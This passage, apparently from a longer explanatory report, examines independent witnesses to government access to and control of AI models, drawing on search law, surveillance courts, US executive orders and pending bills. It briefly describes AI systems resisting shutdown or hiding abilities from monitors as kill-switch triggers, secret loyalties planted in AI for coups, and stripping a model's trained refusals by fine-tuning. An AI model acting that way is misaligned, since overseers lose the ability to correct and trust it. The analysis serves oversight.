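# Independent witnesses to government access to and control of AI systems on national security grounds

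## What a witness requirement is and where the idea comes from

A witness requirement is a rule that bars a state from acting on an AI system on national security grounds unless an independent person or body sees the act, keeps a record of it and can report it. This is a working term with no settled legal meaning. It covers both access and control. A state gains *access* when it tests, uses, copies or alters an AI system that a company holds. It exercises *control* when it orders the company to withhold, restrict, change or shut down the system, or excludes the system from use. Governments now do both. The 2026 disputes between the United States and the AI company Anthropic, over a supply-chain designation and an export order, have made the question of who watches these acts a practical one.

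The problem is older than AI. An agency that reports a threat usually also judges how serious it is and what to do about it, and when the evidence is secret, no outsider can check either judgment. Security scholars call the political side of this securitisation. Once officials present an issue as an existential threat, they can take exceptional measures within a small circle, without the usual debate and disclosure. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence think tank, applied the idea to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary government preview of certain models before release, and a classified threshold determines which models are covered. The European Union's AI Office can also demand information from developers and evaluate their models, but under published articles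 of the AI Act. RUSI accepts that states may have good reason to look at these models. It objects to secret criteria, because a developer cannot dispute where officials have drawn a line if it does not know where the line is.

Classified information is information that officials have marked as harmful to national security if disclosed. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage. To read such material, a person needs a clearance, which is official permission, and a work-related reason. A secrecy claim is a government's statement to a court or a company that it cannot disclose facts or reasons without harming national security. The executive initially decides what is secret and who may see it, so an outside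 witness will normally need a clearance from the government they are supposed to watch.

### Four questions

A witness requirement has four parts: who sees the act, when they see it, what record they keep, and to whom they can report. A weakness in any one of these can undermine the rest. A company engineer who sets up an agency's account sees the access, but works for an interested party, and a secrecy order may forbid any report. An inspector who reads the file a year later may be fully independent but still see only what the agency chose to write down.

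Witnessing an act is different from approving it beforehand or reviewing it afterwards, and Germany's Criminal Procedure Code treats the three separately. A court must approve a telephone tap, though in urgent cases the prosecutor may order one that lapses unless the court confirms it within three working days. For later review, the federal government must report to parliament on the previous year's bugging of private homes, with the number of premises and people, the length of each operation, and whether the people concerned ever learned of it. The judge does not observe the tap being carried out, and members of parliament cannot tell from the totals what happened in any one home. The Code provides for a witness at physical searches instead.

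One person can hold more than one of these roles. A witness may well have the power to stop what he or she sees, but the definition does not require it. Even a witness who can only watch, write and report changes the official's position, because the official knows that a second account will exist.

### Witnesses in ordinary searches

When German police search a home or business without a judge or prosecutor present, section 105(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure requires them to call in, "if possible", a municipal official or two residents of the district as witnesses. The residents may not be police officers or investigators for the prosecution. Under the section, the witnesses have no power to halt the search and no duty to write anything down, and it does not specify anyone to whom they can complain. The officers must record and seal what they take and give the person searched a list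 on request.

It is unclear what happens legally if the police search without a witness. In a case from Kassel, the defendant asked the court to disregard objects from his flat because the police had not called in a neutral witness. The trial court refused because his lawyer had been present, though the defence said this was only for part of the time. The BGH (2023), Germany's highest court for criminal appeals, dismissed his complaint because he had not set out what the officers testified about the course of the search. It left open whether a breach of section 105(2) can ever make the evidence unusable.

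The English supervising solicitor has more to do. A search order is a civil order that lets a claimant's lawyers enter the defendant's premises and secure evidence that might otherwise disappear. The judge grants it after hearing only the claimant, and *Supervising Solicitors*, a guide by the law firm HCR Law, explains the role as a counterweight to that one-sided hearing. The Ministry of Justice's *Model for a Search and Imaging Order* (2025) sets out the details. It took effect on 6 April 2025 along with new court rules, according to *Search and imaging orders*, in which Jennings, de Jongh and Oakley draw on their own experience as supervising solicitors.

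The solicitor, who must come from outside the claimant's law firm, serves the order, explains it in everyday language, and tells the defendant of their right to take legal advice and ask the court to change or cancel it. The defendant can ask for a delay of up to two hours, or longer if the solicitor agrees, and during that time may hand the solicitor documents that seem legally privileged or self-incriminating. The solicitor returns those that are clearly protected and holds the doubtful ones until the court rules. The solicitor then supervises the search and writes a report, which goes to both sides and the judge within 48 hours of the search ending. That deadline is the model order's default, and a judge can change it.

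If the order allows the claimant's side to copy the entire contents of computers and online accounts, an independent IT expert makes two copies and keeps them for the court. The claimant may not open them without the court's permission. The supervising solicitor has no say in whether the judge should have made the order. Supervising solicitors answer to the court, but HCR Law notes that the claimant's solicitors pay them.

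In California, the witness conducts the search. California Penal Code *Section 1524* (2024), in the version in force until 1 January 2026, applies to documents held by lawyers, doctors, psychotherapists and clergy who are not reasonably suspected of a related crime. A court that issues a warrant for such documents must appoint a special master to accompany the officers. The special master is an unpaid attorney from the lists described in the State Bar of California's *Special Master Rules Penal Code 1524*. In *Gordon v. Superior Court* (1997), the California Court of Appeal described the procedure for a lawyer's office. The special master tells the lawyer what the warrant covers, invites the lawyer to hand it over, and searches if the lawyer declines. Anything the lawyer says should stay private is sealed and sent to a judge, and under the statute the hearing should take place within three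 days. Officers may accompany the special master during the search, but they may not examine the items unless the person searched agrees.

The special master must keep what he or she learns confidential and may disclose it only in direct response to the court, so he or she may not volunteer a concern to anyone else. A professional who is a suspect cannot claim this protection under the section. If no special master is available within a reasonable time, the magistrate may let the party that sought the warrant conduct the search itself, following the same procedure. In *People v. Superior Court (Laff)* (2001), a case before the Supreme Court of California, attorneys who had not been charged with any crime asked for a special master or, failing that, for the seized material to be sealed. They got neither, and investigators examined and took away computers and files.

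These arrangements differ most in what happens when no witness turns up. German police may search anyway, and a Californian magistrate may let the people who requested the search carry it out, whereas the guidance notes to the English model say that a court should never grant a search order without the supervising solicitor's protections. On the definition above, the English rule comes closest to a true witness requirement. In all of these arrangements, however, the person searched normally finds out at once, is often in the room, and can go to court the next day. The arrangements rely on this, and it is usually missing when a government acts in secret.

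### Secret scrutiny by outsiders

American intelligence agencies worked for decades without independent witnesses. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee under Frank Church of Idaho examined their records. It found that the CIA had opened and photographed private letters, and that the FBI had tried to disrupt lawful political groups and discredit Martin Luther King. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had obtained millions of private telegrams between 1947 and 1975 under a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies. In the second volume of its final report (April 1976), the committee blamed the abuses mainly on the failure to apply ordinary constitutional checks to intelligence work. The telegram arrangement is the closest precedent for government access to AI systems, because the companies cooperated without their customers' knowledge and no outsider had the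 job of asking about it.

Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The target of an ordinary police wiretap usually learns of it afterwards and can contest it in open court, but that openness would have exposed intelligence operations. In nearly all cases, the Act replaced public scrutiny with secret scrutiny by outsiders. Federal judges, sitting as a secret court, consider the government's application, and committees of Congress receive reports. The public has to trust these outsiders, who depend heavily on what the government chooses to show them.

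### Why access to a model differs from a wiretap

A law written for wiretaps does not transfer easily to AI because of how AI systems work. An AI model consists chiefly of its weights, the numbers set by training, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests and receive answers. Developers use fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training on a smaller set of examples, to make models refuse dangerous requests. Someone who holds the weights can use fine-tuning to remove those refusals. Developers also screen requests and answers with separate filters, which are even easier to remove because whoever runs a copy of the model can leave them off.

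A German interception order must identify the telephone number or device, the type and extent of the measure, and its duration and end point, and it runs for at most three months before a court has to renew it. When the tap ends, the agency stops receiving new conversations. But an agency that has a copy of a model's weights can keep using it without limit, for tasks that nobody mentioned in the original request. It can also fine-tune the copy into something the developer has never tested, and run it on its own machines, where the developer has no record of its use. An expiry date on an order for model weights therefore means little unless somebody can confirm that the agency has deleted every copy.

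What a witness can see therefore depends on how the agency gets access. If the agency sends its requests through the company's servers, they can keep a log of who did what to the model, when and under which authority. Once the weights leave the company's premises, a witness who was present only at the handover can't see how the agency uses the model, which matters more. The English rule on computer images addresses a similar problem by leaving the copy with a neutral expert. That suits a claimant who needs to read some documents, but it would be harder to apply to an agency that wants to run a model every day.

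Some developers publish their models' weights, so a state can download a model without any company noticing. RUSI observes that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed sharply and that some open models perform close to frontier systems on cyber benchmarks, although closed models still lead in the most difficult exploitation work. A witness requirement that covers only what companies hold will miss a state's use of these open models.

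### Two dangers

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes the most far-reaching argument for outside scrutiny. The argument is that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern, but advanced AI could make them less dependent on other people. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that others then adopt, such as military robots. Or a few senior officials could get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyber attack, and use them to gather power until a coup became feasible.

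The case for witnesses takes this argument one step further. Every soldier or clerk who has to carry out an unlawful order also knows about it and might refuse or tell others. If AI systems do the work, there are no such witnesses, and the law would have to provide them. Davidson and colleagues themselves recommend audits for secret loyalties, more oversight of frontier AI projects, shared access for several parties, and government buying from more than one supplier.

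Their argument concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and no actual case exists to test it against. Forethought also counts the leaders of AI projects among the most likely plotters, along with heads of state and military officials, and a witness who watches only the government would miss the project leaders. The lesser abuses that the Church Committee found needed no advanced technology, and they are probably the better guide to what a witness would see in an ordinary year.

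The opposite danger is that a real threat goes unanswered because review is slow or leaks. By Anthropic's account, which RUSI cites, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. A rule that kept security agencies away from AI companies could make the weights easier to steal.

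Delay may have done damage before. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that FBI agents in Minneapolis wanted to search the belongings of Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious flight student, in August 2001, but that headquarters thought the evidence was too thin to seek an order under the 1978 Act. The request never reached a judge. The law still contributed to the delay, because officials held back based on their own reading of what it required.

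Speed depends partly on engineering. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a channel for urgent warnings that the US government set up in 1959. According to a declassified CIA account, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. CRITIC is used to send warnings, not to make decisions, so it shows only that a message can reach the right people quickly. A witness without a veto needs little more than that, because no one has to wait for the witness's approval, and a witness who is already on call need not delay anything by watching.

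The risk of leaks is harder to weigh. Each additional person with a clearance could leak, and an agency that lost an operation this way would have good reason to keep the loss secret, so the public record probably understates the problem. One answer is to keep the scrutiny inside the project. For a hypothetical AI project under direct US government control, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes internal auditors, a separate risk-monitoring team, and a dissent channel in which a surrogate speaks for worried employees so that they can stay anonymous. Such staff may be less likely to leak, but they depend on the project for their jobs. Her plan also includes a board of technical experts to which Congress would give binding authority over key decisions. Of these bodies, the board best fits the sense of "witness" used here, provided that its members do not answer to the people running the project.

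## Which government actions on AI systems need a witness

Every extra witness adds some risk of leaks or delay, so a government action that takes little and has no lasting effect calls for lighter witnessing than one that nobody can reverse. It helps to grade actions by what the government holds afterwards, from a few of the model's answers to the whole model, and by whether the effects can be undone.

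### From testing to shutdown

Testing before release requires the least access. Agency staff can give the model questions and tasks through the company's servers, and the company can close their account when they finish, but they keep what they have learned. A test of hacking ability may reveal real flaws in widely used software, which an agency that runs its own cyber operations could use. The company's access log is probably enough here if someone outside the agency compares samples of it with the test plan.

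Ordinary use under contract is harder to watch because there is so much of it. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that directs security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A witness can't observe every use, but logs and unannounced inspections are realistic. An inspector should look first at uses that affect people outside the agency, because those people have no way of knowing that a model sorted their messages or put their name on a list.

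An agency may also want to use a model without its usual restrictions. These include contract terms and refusals that the developer has trained into the model. Restoring a contract term later does not undo the loss of privacy for people the agency searched for in the meantime. A witness should therefore learn in advance which restrictions the agency wants lifted, for what purpose and for how long, and should see the log while the use continues.

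Copying the weights is the hardest act to undo. The witness should be present when the agency makes the copy, have access to the machines that run it, and confirm its deletion at the end. Even then, the witness can hardly prove that no other copies exist.

If the government orders the company to change a model, the company can restore the old version as long as someone has kept it. The danger is that, until then, customers may be using an altered system without knowing it. The secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe would be one such change. A lawyer would not detect a secret loyalty by reading the order, so the witness needs a technical expert who can compare the model before and after the change.

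Blocking a release or shutting down a model leaves the weights with the company, and an official can quickly withdraw either order, but time and trust are still lost. When the US government used an export order in June 2026 to take Anthropic's frontier models out of service for nineteen days, customers learned without warning that a decision with no published criteria could switch off a critical supplier (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). An unreleased model rarely presents an emergency, so the government can usually get independent approval before it blocks a release. A shutdown may be too urgent for that, in which case the witness should hear of it at once and an independent decision should follow within days.

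The table sets these acts beside the powers that governments have or claim. The last column is a proposal and describes no existing law.

| Act | Legal power | Who decides now | Who can appeal | Proposed witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Executive Order 14409, with the company's consent | The company decides whether to take part; the NSA director decides whether the model is covered | The order creates no right of appeal | Light: shared access log, samples read by an outside inspector |
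| Ordinary use | Government contract | Agency and company | The company, over the contract | Light: logs and unannounced inspections |
| Use with restrictions removed | New contract terms; possibly the Defense Production Act | Agency and company, or the president's delegate | The company, in court | Medium: notice before use, live view of the log |
| Copying weights | Contract; possibly the Defense Production Act | Agency and company, or the president's delegate | The company, in court | Heavy: prior approval, presence at the copying, checks on use and deletion |
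| Ordering changes | Defense Production Act (disputed); British and Australian notices, for services they cover | The president's delegate; a British or Australian minister, with a second approval | The company, through review or in court | Heavy: prior approval, expert comparison, old version kept |
| Excluding a supplier | US procurement statutes | Head of the agency | The company, within limits | Medium: cleared witness reads the evidence before the exclusion takes effect |
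| Blocking release | US export controls, where a release counts as an export | Commerce Department | The company, mostly inside the department | Heavy: prior approval on the full evidence |
| Shutdown | US export controls, as in June 2026; Homeland Security under a pending bill | Commerce Department; under the bill, the Homeland Security secretary | As for blocking; under the bill, the company in a federal appeals court | Heavy: witness told at once, independent decision within days |

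An act can move down the table while it is under way. In a preview, an agency may begin by sending questions to the company's servers, then ask for fewer refusals, and later ask for a copy of the system. Each step should count as a new act with its own entry in the log. Otherwise an agency approved for the lightest form of access could get the heaviest without further approval.

### Powers to compel, block and exclude

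The strongest American power over suppliers is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Section 101 allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and to make companies accept government orders and fill them ahead of other work. Presidents have delegated this power to department heads. Wilful refusal is a crime. A company that complies is immune from damages even if a court later finds the order invalid, so it has less reason to contest the order.

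In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The main question was whether a power to buy what a company sells also covers a version that the company does not sell.

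The Act would easily cover an order for priority access to the existing service. It is less clear that the Pentagon could demand the same model without the two limits. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order if it does not perform the service ordered, or if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage limits are terms of sale. The government could reply that the phrase means commercial terms such as price and delivery, and that the regulations let the department direct a company to accept the order anyway.

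An order to retrain the model would go furthest, because engineers would have to make something that does not yet exist. But Anthropic had already built government versions of Claude that refuse less often when they handle classified material, so the Pentagon could argue that custom training is one of the company's services. The company might then invoke the First Amendment, since American courts have treated some computer code as speech. These arguments remain untested, because the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from defence procurement instead of carrying out its threat. The exact text of an order matters to a witness because "provide the model" could mean any of three different acts.

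Export controls require a licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which companies usually sue federal agencies. A company can appeal inside the Commerce Department, and in court it can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

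How far the controls cover AI models is debatable. An earlier bill assumed that the department could stop exports of advanced chips but had no clear authority over transfers of AI systems themselves, according to CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site. A trade site is weak evidence on a point of law, but probably no one would have drafted the bill if the department had obviously had that authority.

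Procurement exclusion is milder in form, because the state only declines to buy. Federal statutes let agencies exclude a supplier they consider a supply chain security risk. One of these statutes, which applies to the Pentagon, lets it withhold its reasons, and if it does, the supplier cannot bring the usual challenge to a contract award. Being labeled a security risk can hurt the supplier more than the lost sales if other customers treat the label as a finding that the product is unsafe.

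Britain and Australia have powers designed for communications companies. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a technical capability notice, which requires an operator to maintain the means to assist with surveillance, or a national security notice, which requires other steps in the interests of national security. A 2024 amendment also lets the minister require advance warning of certain changes to a service. Part 15 of Australia's Telecommunications Act 1997 allows compulsory notices to companies whose electronic services have at least one user in the country. In both countries, the recipient must normally keep the notice secret, and a second office-holder must approve the most demanding kinds of notice.

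Neither Australia nor Britain wrote its law with AI models in mind. The Australian definition is wide enough to cover most online chatbots. The British one depends on whether the company provides a telecommunications service, which is less certain for a firm that mainly trains models. Australian notices cannot require a company to build a systemic weakness into a form of electronic protection. This rule protects encryption, but it is doubtful whether it would protect a model's trained refusals, so the main safeguard in the Australian scheme might not apply to a notice aimed at them.

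The European Union's AI Act leaves a different gap. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" carrying out the activity. It does so because the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. If a police force later uses such a system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

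The wording about entities probably matters a good deal. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that a state could not escape EU privacy law by making telecoms companies hand over data in bulk on security grounds, because the companies were subject to that law. A company that runs a model solely for an intelligence service would find it harder to argue that it is subject to the AI Act in the same way. The Act still covers a developer's general commercial model, but the AI Office in Brussels has no role as witness when a national agency uses that model for security work alone, so any witness has to come from national law.

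### Executive Order 14409

The main American instrument for testing AI models is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns defence against hackers. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening their own networks, and it required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for software flaws. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

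Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmark measures cyber abilities and sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

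Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before the planned release to the other trusted partners, and the public may have to wait much longer. Breaking Defense (2026) describes the window more broadly, as 30 days before publication. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order*. Google, Microsoft and several other companies had already agreed in May to give the government access for national security purposes, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system* reported.

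The order requires appropriate protection for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, along with limits on use and safeguards against insiders. It does not specify whether "access" means sending questions to a model or receiving its weights, which are at opposite ends of the scale above. It provides for no independent observer, access log or report to Congress. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If an agency breaks the limits on use, a developer must first find out, and can then rely only on whatever agreement it has signed.

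Government access also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems would become a target as they accumulated sensitive details about many companies' models. After a breach, a company could at least use a log of the files the agency had received to learn what it had lost.

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Industry representatives were due at the White House the next day to discuss it. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).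 It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed among the unknowns which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing those models with other governments.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test is easier to train for and a list of the exact abilities that worry the NSA could help an adversary. The case for keeping everything secret is much weaker. De Mooy points to export controls, where the government for decades published thresholds such as encryption key length but kept its assessment methods classified. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) draws the same contrast with the EU AI Act as RUSI does.

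The usual public threshold for AI is based on the amount of computing used in training. The EU sets it at 10²⁵ operations, and an earlier American threshold was 10²⁶. De Mooy accepts that this is a crude screen, because developers can stay just below the threshold or add dangerous abilities later with little computing. She would combine it with unclassified categories of capability, so that a developer could predict before training ends whether the government would want to review the model. She also asks for annual figures on the number of reviews, their length and their outcomes. Because there are so few frontier developers, even totals might identify a particular company, but they would reveal very little about the tests.

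### Consent under pressure

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 suggests how the process may work in practice. For about two weeks, only approved organisations could use the model. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations had access and that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. The episode also did not clarify when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension or what happens when time runs out. Her essay is an opinion piece, and she infers government pressure from the course of events without citing any government instruction to OpenAI.

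The other event came days after the June order, when the administration reportedly directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models. De Mooy mentions this in a single sentence, so it needs better confirmation. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explains. CAISI belongs to the executive and would not qualify as an independent witness, but outside researchers could read its published reports and dispute them, which they cannot do with an unpublished NSA finding.

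Conner's title calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. On this reading, the framework is voluntary in law, but a company with federal contracts and foreign customers cannot safely refuse. The White House says companies decide for themselves, and Section 3 of the order supports this by ruling out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. De Mooy notes that an executive order could not impose such requirements without a statute behind it in any case, and she names the Defense Production Act as the obvious candidate.

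Both descriptions can be accurate. Breaking Defense observes that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's role in setting the benchmark, although the June order attaches no penalty or duty to the label "covered frontier model". The pressure to cooperate comes from outside that order. The export order against Anthropic followed within weeks, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how that episode affects industry's compliance. De Mooy thinks companies have probably calculated that resistance would hurt them more than cooperation, but she names none that refused a preview and suffered for it. If a developer declined a preview, released its model on schedule and kept its contracts, that would be good evidence for the White House's view.

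A witness would be useful whichever side is right. To document consent, the witness can record who asked for access, the words they used, and what the official said would happen if the company declined. A short record made at the time would be more useful than the conflicting recollections of the company and the agency a year later.

The president and several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Participating companies agree to let an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether their safety controls work, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord is voluntary, and the government appoints no common auditor. These auditors examine the companies, and Business Standard does not describe any way for them to see what agencies do with the models.

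### Two bills

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants to make the review compulsory. On the day of the June order, he complained in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". He announced his American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

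MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first release and again after substantial modifications. They would also have to hand over information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the access as "full", which could include the weights.

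If the government misses the deadline, the company may release the model. This protects developers against indefinite delay, one of De Mooy's main complaints about the current process, but not against a bad decision made on time. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, so a review could end in an order to change it. Neither outlet mentions an appeal or an independent observer. The Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Pentagon and the NSA, so the whole process would stay within the executive branch.

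Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government review. He may well be right, but a witness would not have to repeat the NSA's tests. One or two people with clearances could check that the agency tested what it said it would test, stayed within its limits and gave reasons that matched its results.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would by contrast apply after something has gone wrong. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Under the text dated 13 July on Lieu's website, the secretary of Homeland Security would first have to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Such incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills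 at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, and loss of control more generally.

The secretary could then order measures proportionate to the incident, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and the technical records of the system's operation, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would verify compliance through its own audit and report to Congress on the incident, the order and the company. A company that defied the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

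A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Government silence thus frees a model under Gottheimer's bill but keeps it switched off under Lieu's. Keeping a system off by default is defensible when it has just killed people, but harder to defend in the weeks that follow, because the draft sets no date on which an order expires.

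Under the draft, the company could seek review in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia within 60 days of the order. This is the clearest outside check in either bill, though the draft has no rules on how the judges or the company would see classified evidence. The report to Congress is a further check, but it has no deadline, and the secretary who made the decision would write it.

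Both bills were still in committee in November. Lieu wanted his passed before the current Congress ends in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). His bill would apply only to systems that used more than $100 million of computing in training and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast also questions whether it would cover a case like the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. That attack began during an internal OpenAI test with an unreleased model, and the bill excludes events within structured testing. In its current form, the bill also would not cover open-weight models, as Lieu acknowledged in an article on his office's *AI kill switch bill* page. No single company can switch off such a model once people have downloaded it.

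Lieu's draft makes the company keep the weights and the operating records, which a witness would need, but the only body that must inspect anything is the department that issued the order. An amendment could place a sealed copy of the records with a neutral expert, much as an English search order does with computer images, and let the appeals court decide who may open it.

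## Approval before access, and within days in an emergency

A government agency should need prior approval from someone independent of it to copy a model's weights, order changes to a model or block a release. The five schemes below cover surveillance and orders to technology companies, and none was designed for AI models. They differ in how much the approver sees and whether a refusal is final.

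| Approver | Who asks | Legal test | Papers seen | Time allowed | Does a refusal bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | A federal officer, with the attorney general's approval | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Sworn application and an official's certification | Draft due at least seven days before the government wants a decision | Yes, unless the government wins an appeal |
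| British judicial commissioner | The minister, after an agency's request | Necessity and proportionality, on judicial review principles | The agency's case and the minister's decision | No fixed limit; three working days for urgent warrants | Yes, unless the Investigatory Powers Commissioner decides otherwise |
| Dutch TIB | The minister, after an agency's request | Lawfulness, including whether milder means would do | The request and the minister's permission | No fixed number of days | Yes, though the minister can appeal in some cases |
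| Canadian Intelligence Commissioner | The minister | Whether the minister's conclusions are reasonable | What the minister had, except cabinet secrets | 30 days, unless both sides agree otherwise | Yes, subject to judicial review |
| Australian assessors | The company facing a notice | Systemic weakness, proportionality, feasibility, least intrusive means | The proposed notice and both sides' views | Within a consultation of normally at least 28 days | No |

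### The American court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in the 1978 Act. Under the U.S. Code, the Chief Justice publicly designates its eleven judges from the federal district courts. A federal officer swears to the facts in an application, a senior official such as the director of the FBI certifies it, and the attorney general approves it. One judge then hears only the government's side and decides whether to grant the application.

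According to the text of the statute on FindLaw, the judge must find probable cause, a reasonable basis in fact, that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using, or about to use, the phone line, account or place that the agency wants to monitor. The judge also checks the agency's "minimisation procedures", its rules on what it may keep and share about Americans. If the target is an American, the judge accepts the official's certification unless it is clearly wrong. The order specifies the target, the method, the kind of information and the period, normally 90 days at most for an American.

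Probable cause would be an awkward test for AI, since a developer whose model an agency wants to copy is usually not suspected of anything. Britain's test of necessity and proportionality fits better. Under American law, a judge also may not treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. An approver for AI could likewise reject a request that rests only on a developer's public criticism of the government.

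The attorney general can authorise surveillance for up to a year without a court order if it is aimed only at channels that foreign powers use among themselves, or at technical signals from property they control, and is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications. The attorney general must still send the court a sealed copy of the certification that these conditions are met, which the court can open later if someone needs to determine whether the surveillance was legal. This rule would be easy to copy for routine testing of models. Officials would not have to wait for a judge, and the sealed copy would stop them from changing their reasons afterwards.

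### Britain's double lock

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency applies to a secretary of state for a warrant. If the minister agrees, a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must also approve the decision before the warrant takes effect. This two-step approval is called the "double lock".

The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality rather than deciding the case afresh. He or she must apply the principles that courts use in judicial review and take enough care to protect privacy. How strict the review is depends on the commissioner. Judicial review can mean asking only whether a reasonable minister could have reached the decision, but where privacy is at stake British judges usually examine more closely whether the intrusion is proportionate. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons.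 The minister can then ask the head of the office, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to decide, unless it was the head who refused.

The same lock applies to the technical capability notices described above. Before giving one, the minister must consult the operator and consider the likely benefits, the number of users, the technical feasibility and the cost. A notice does not authorise anyone to collect data, so the agency still needs a warrant to use the capability. An AI law could likewise require one approval to build a version of a model that refuses less often and another for each use of it.

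An operator that objects can ask the minister to review the notice. The minister must then consult a technical advisory board on feasibility and cost, and a judicial commissioner on proportionality. Both must let the operator present its case. Since amendments in 2024, the operator may not make changes during the review that would reduce its ability to assist. An AI developer in that position might have to postpone a new safeguard for months. Much of this process happens in secret, as Apple's dispute over a British notice shows (discussed in a later section).

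### Dutch and Canadian checks on ministers

The Netherlands set up the TIB, a three-member review board, under its Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017. Two members must have long experience as judges, and the third can be a technical expert. To tap a line or hack a device, for example, the civilian or military intelligence service first gets permission from its minister. The board then decides whether that permission is lawful. It asks whether the measure is necessary and proportionate, whether a milder one would do, and whether the service has aimed it as narrowly as possible. If the board finds the permission unlawful, the permission lapses.

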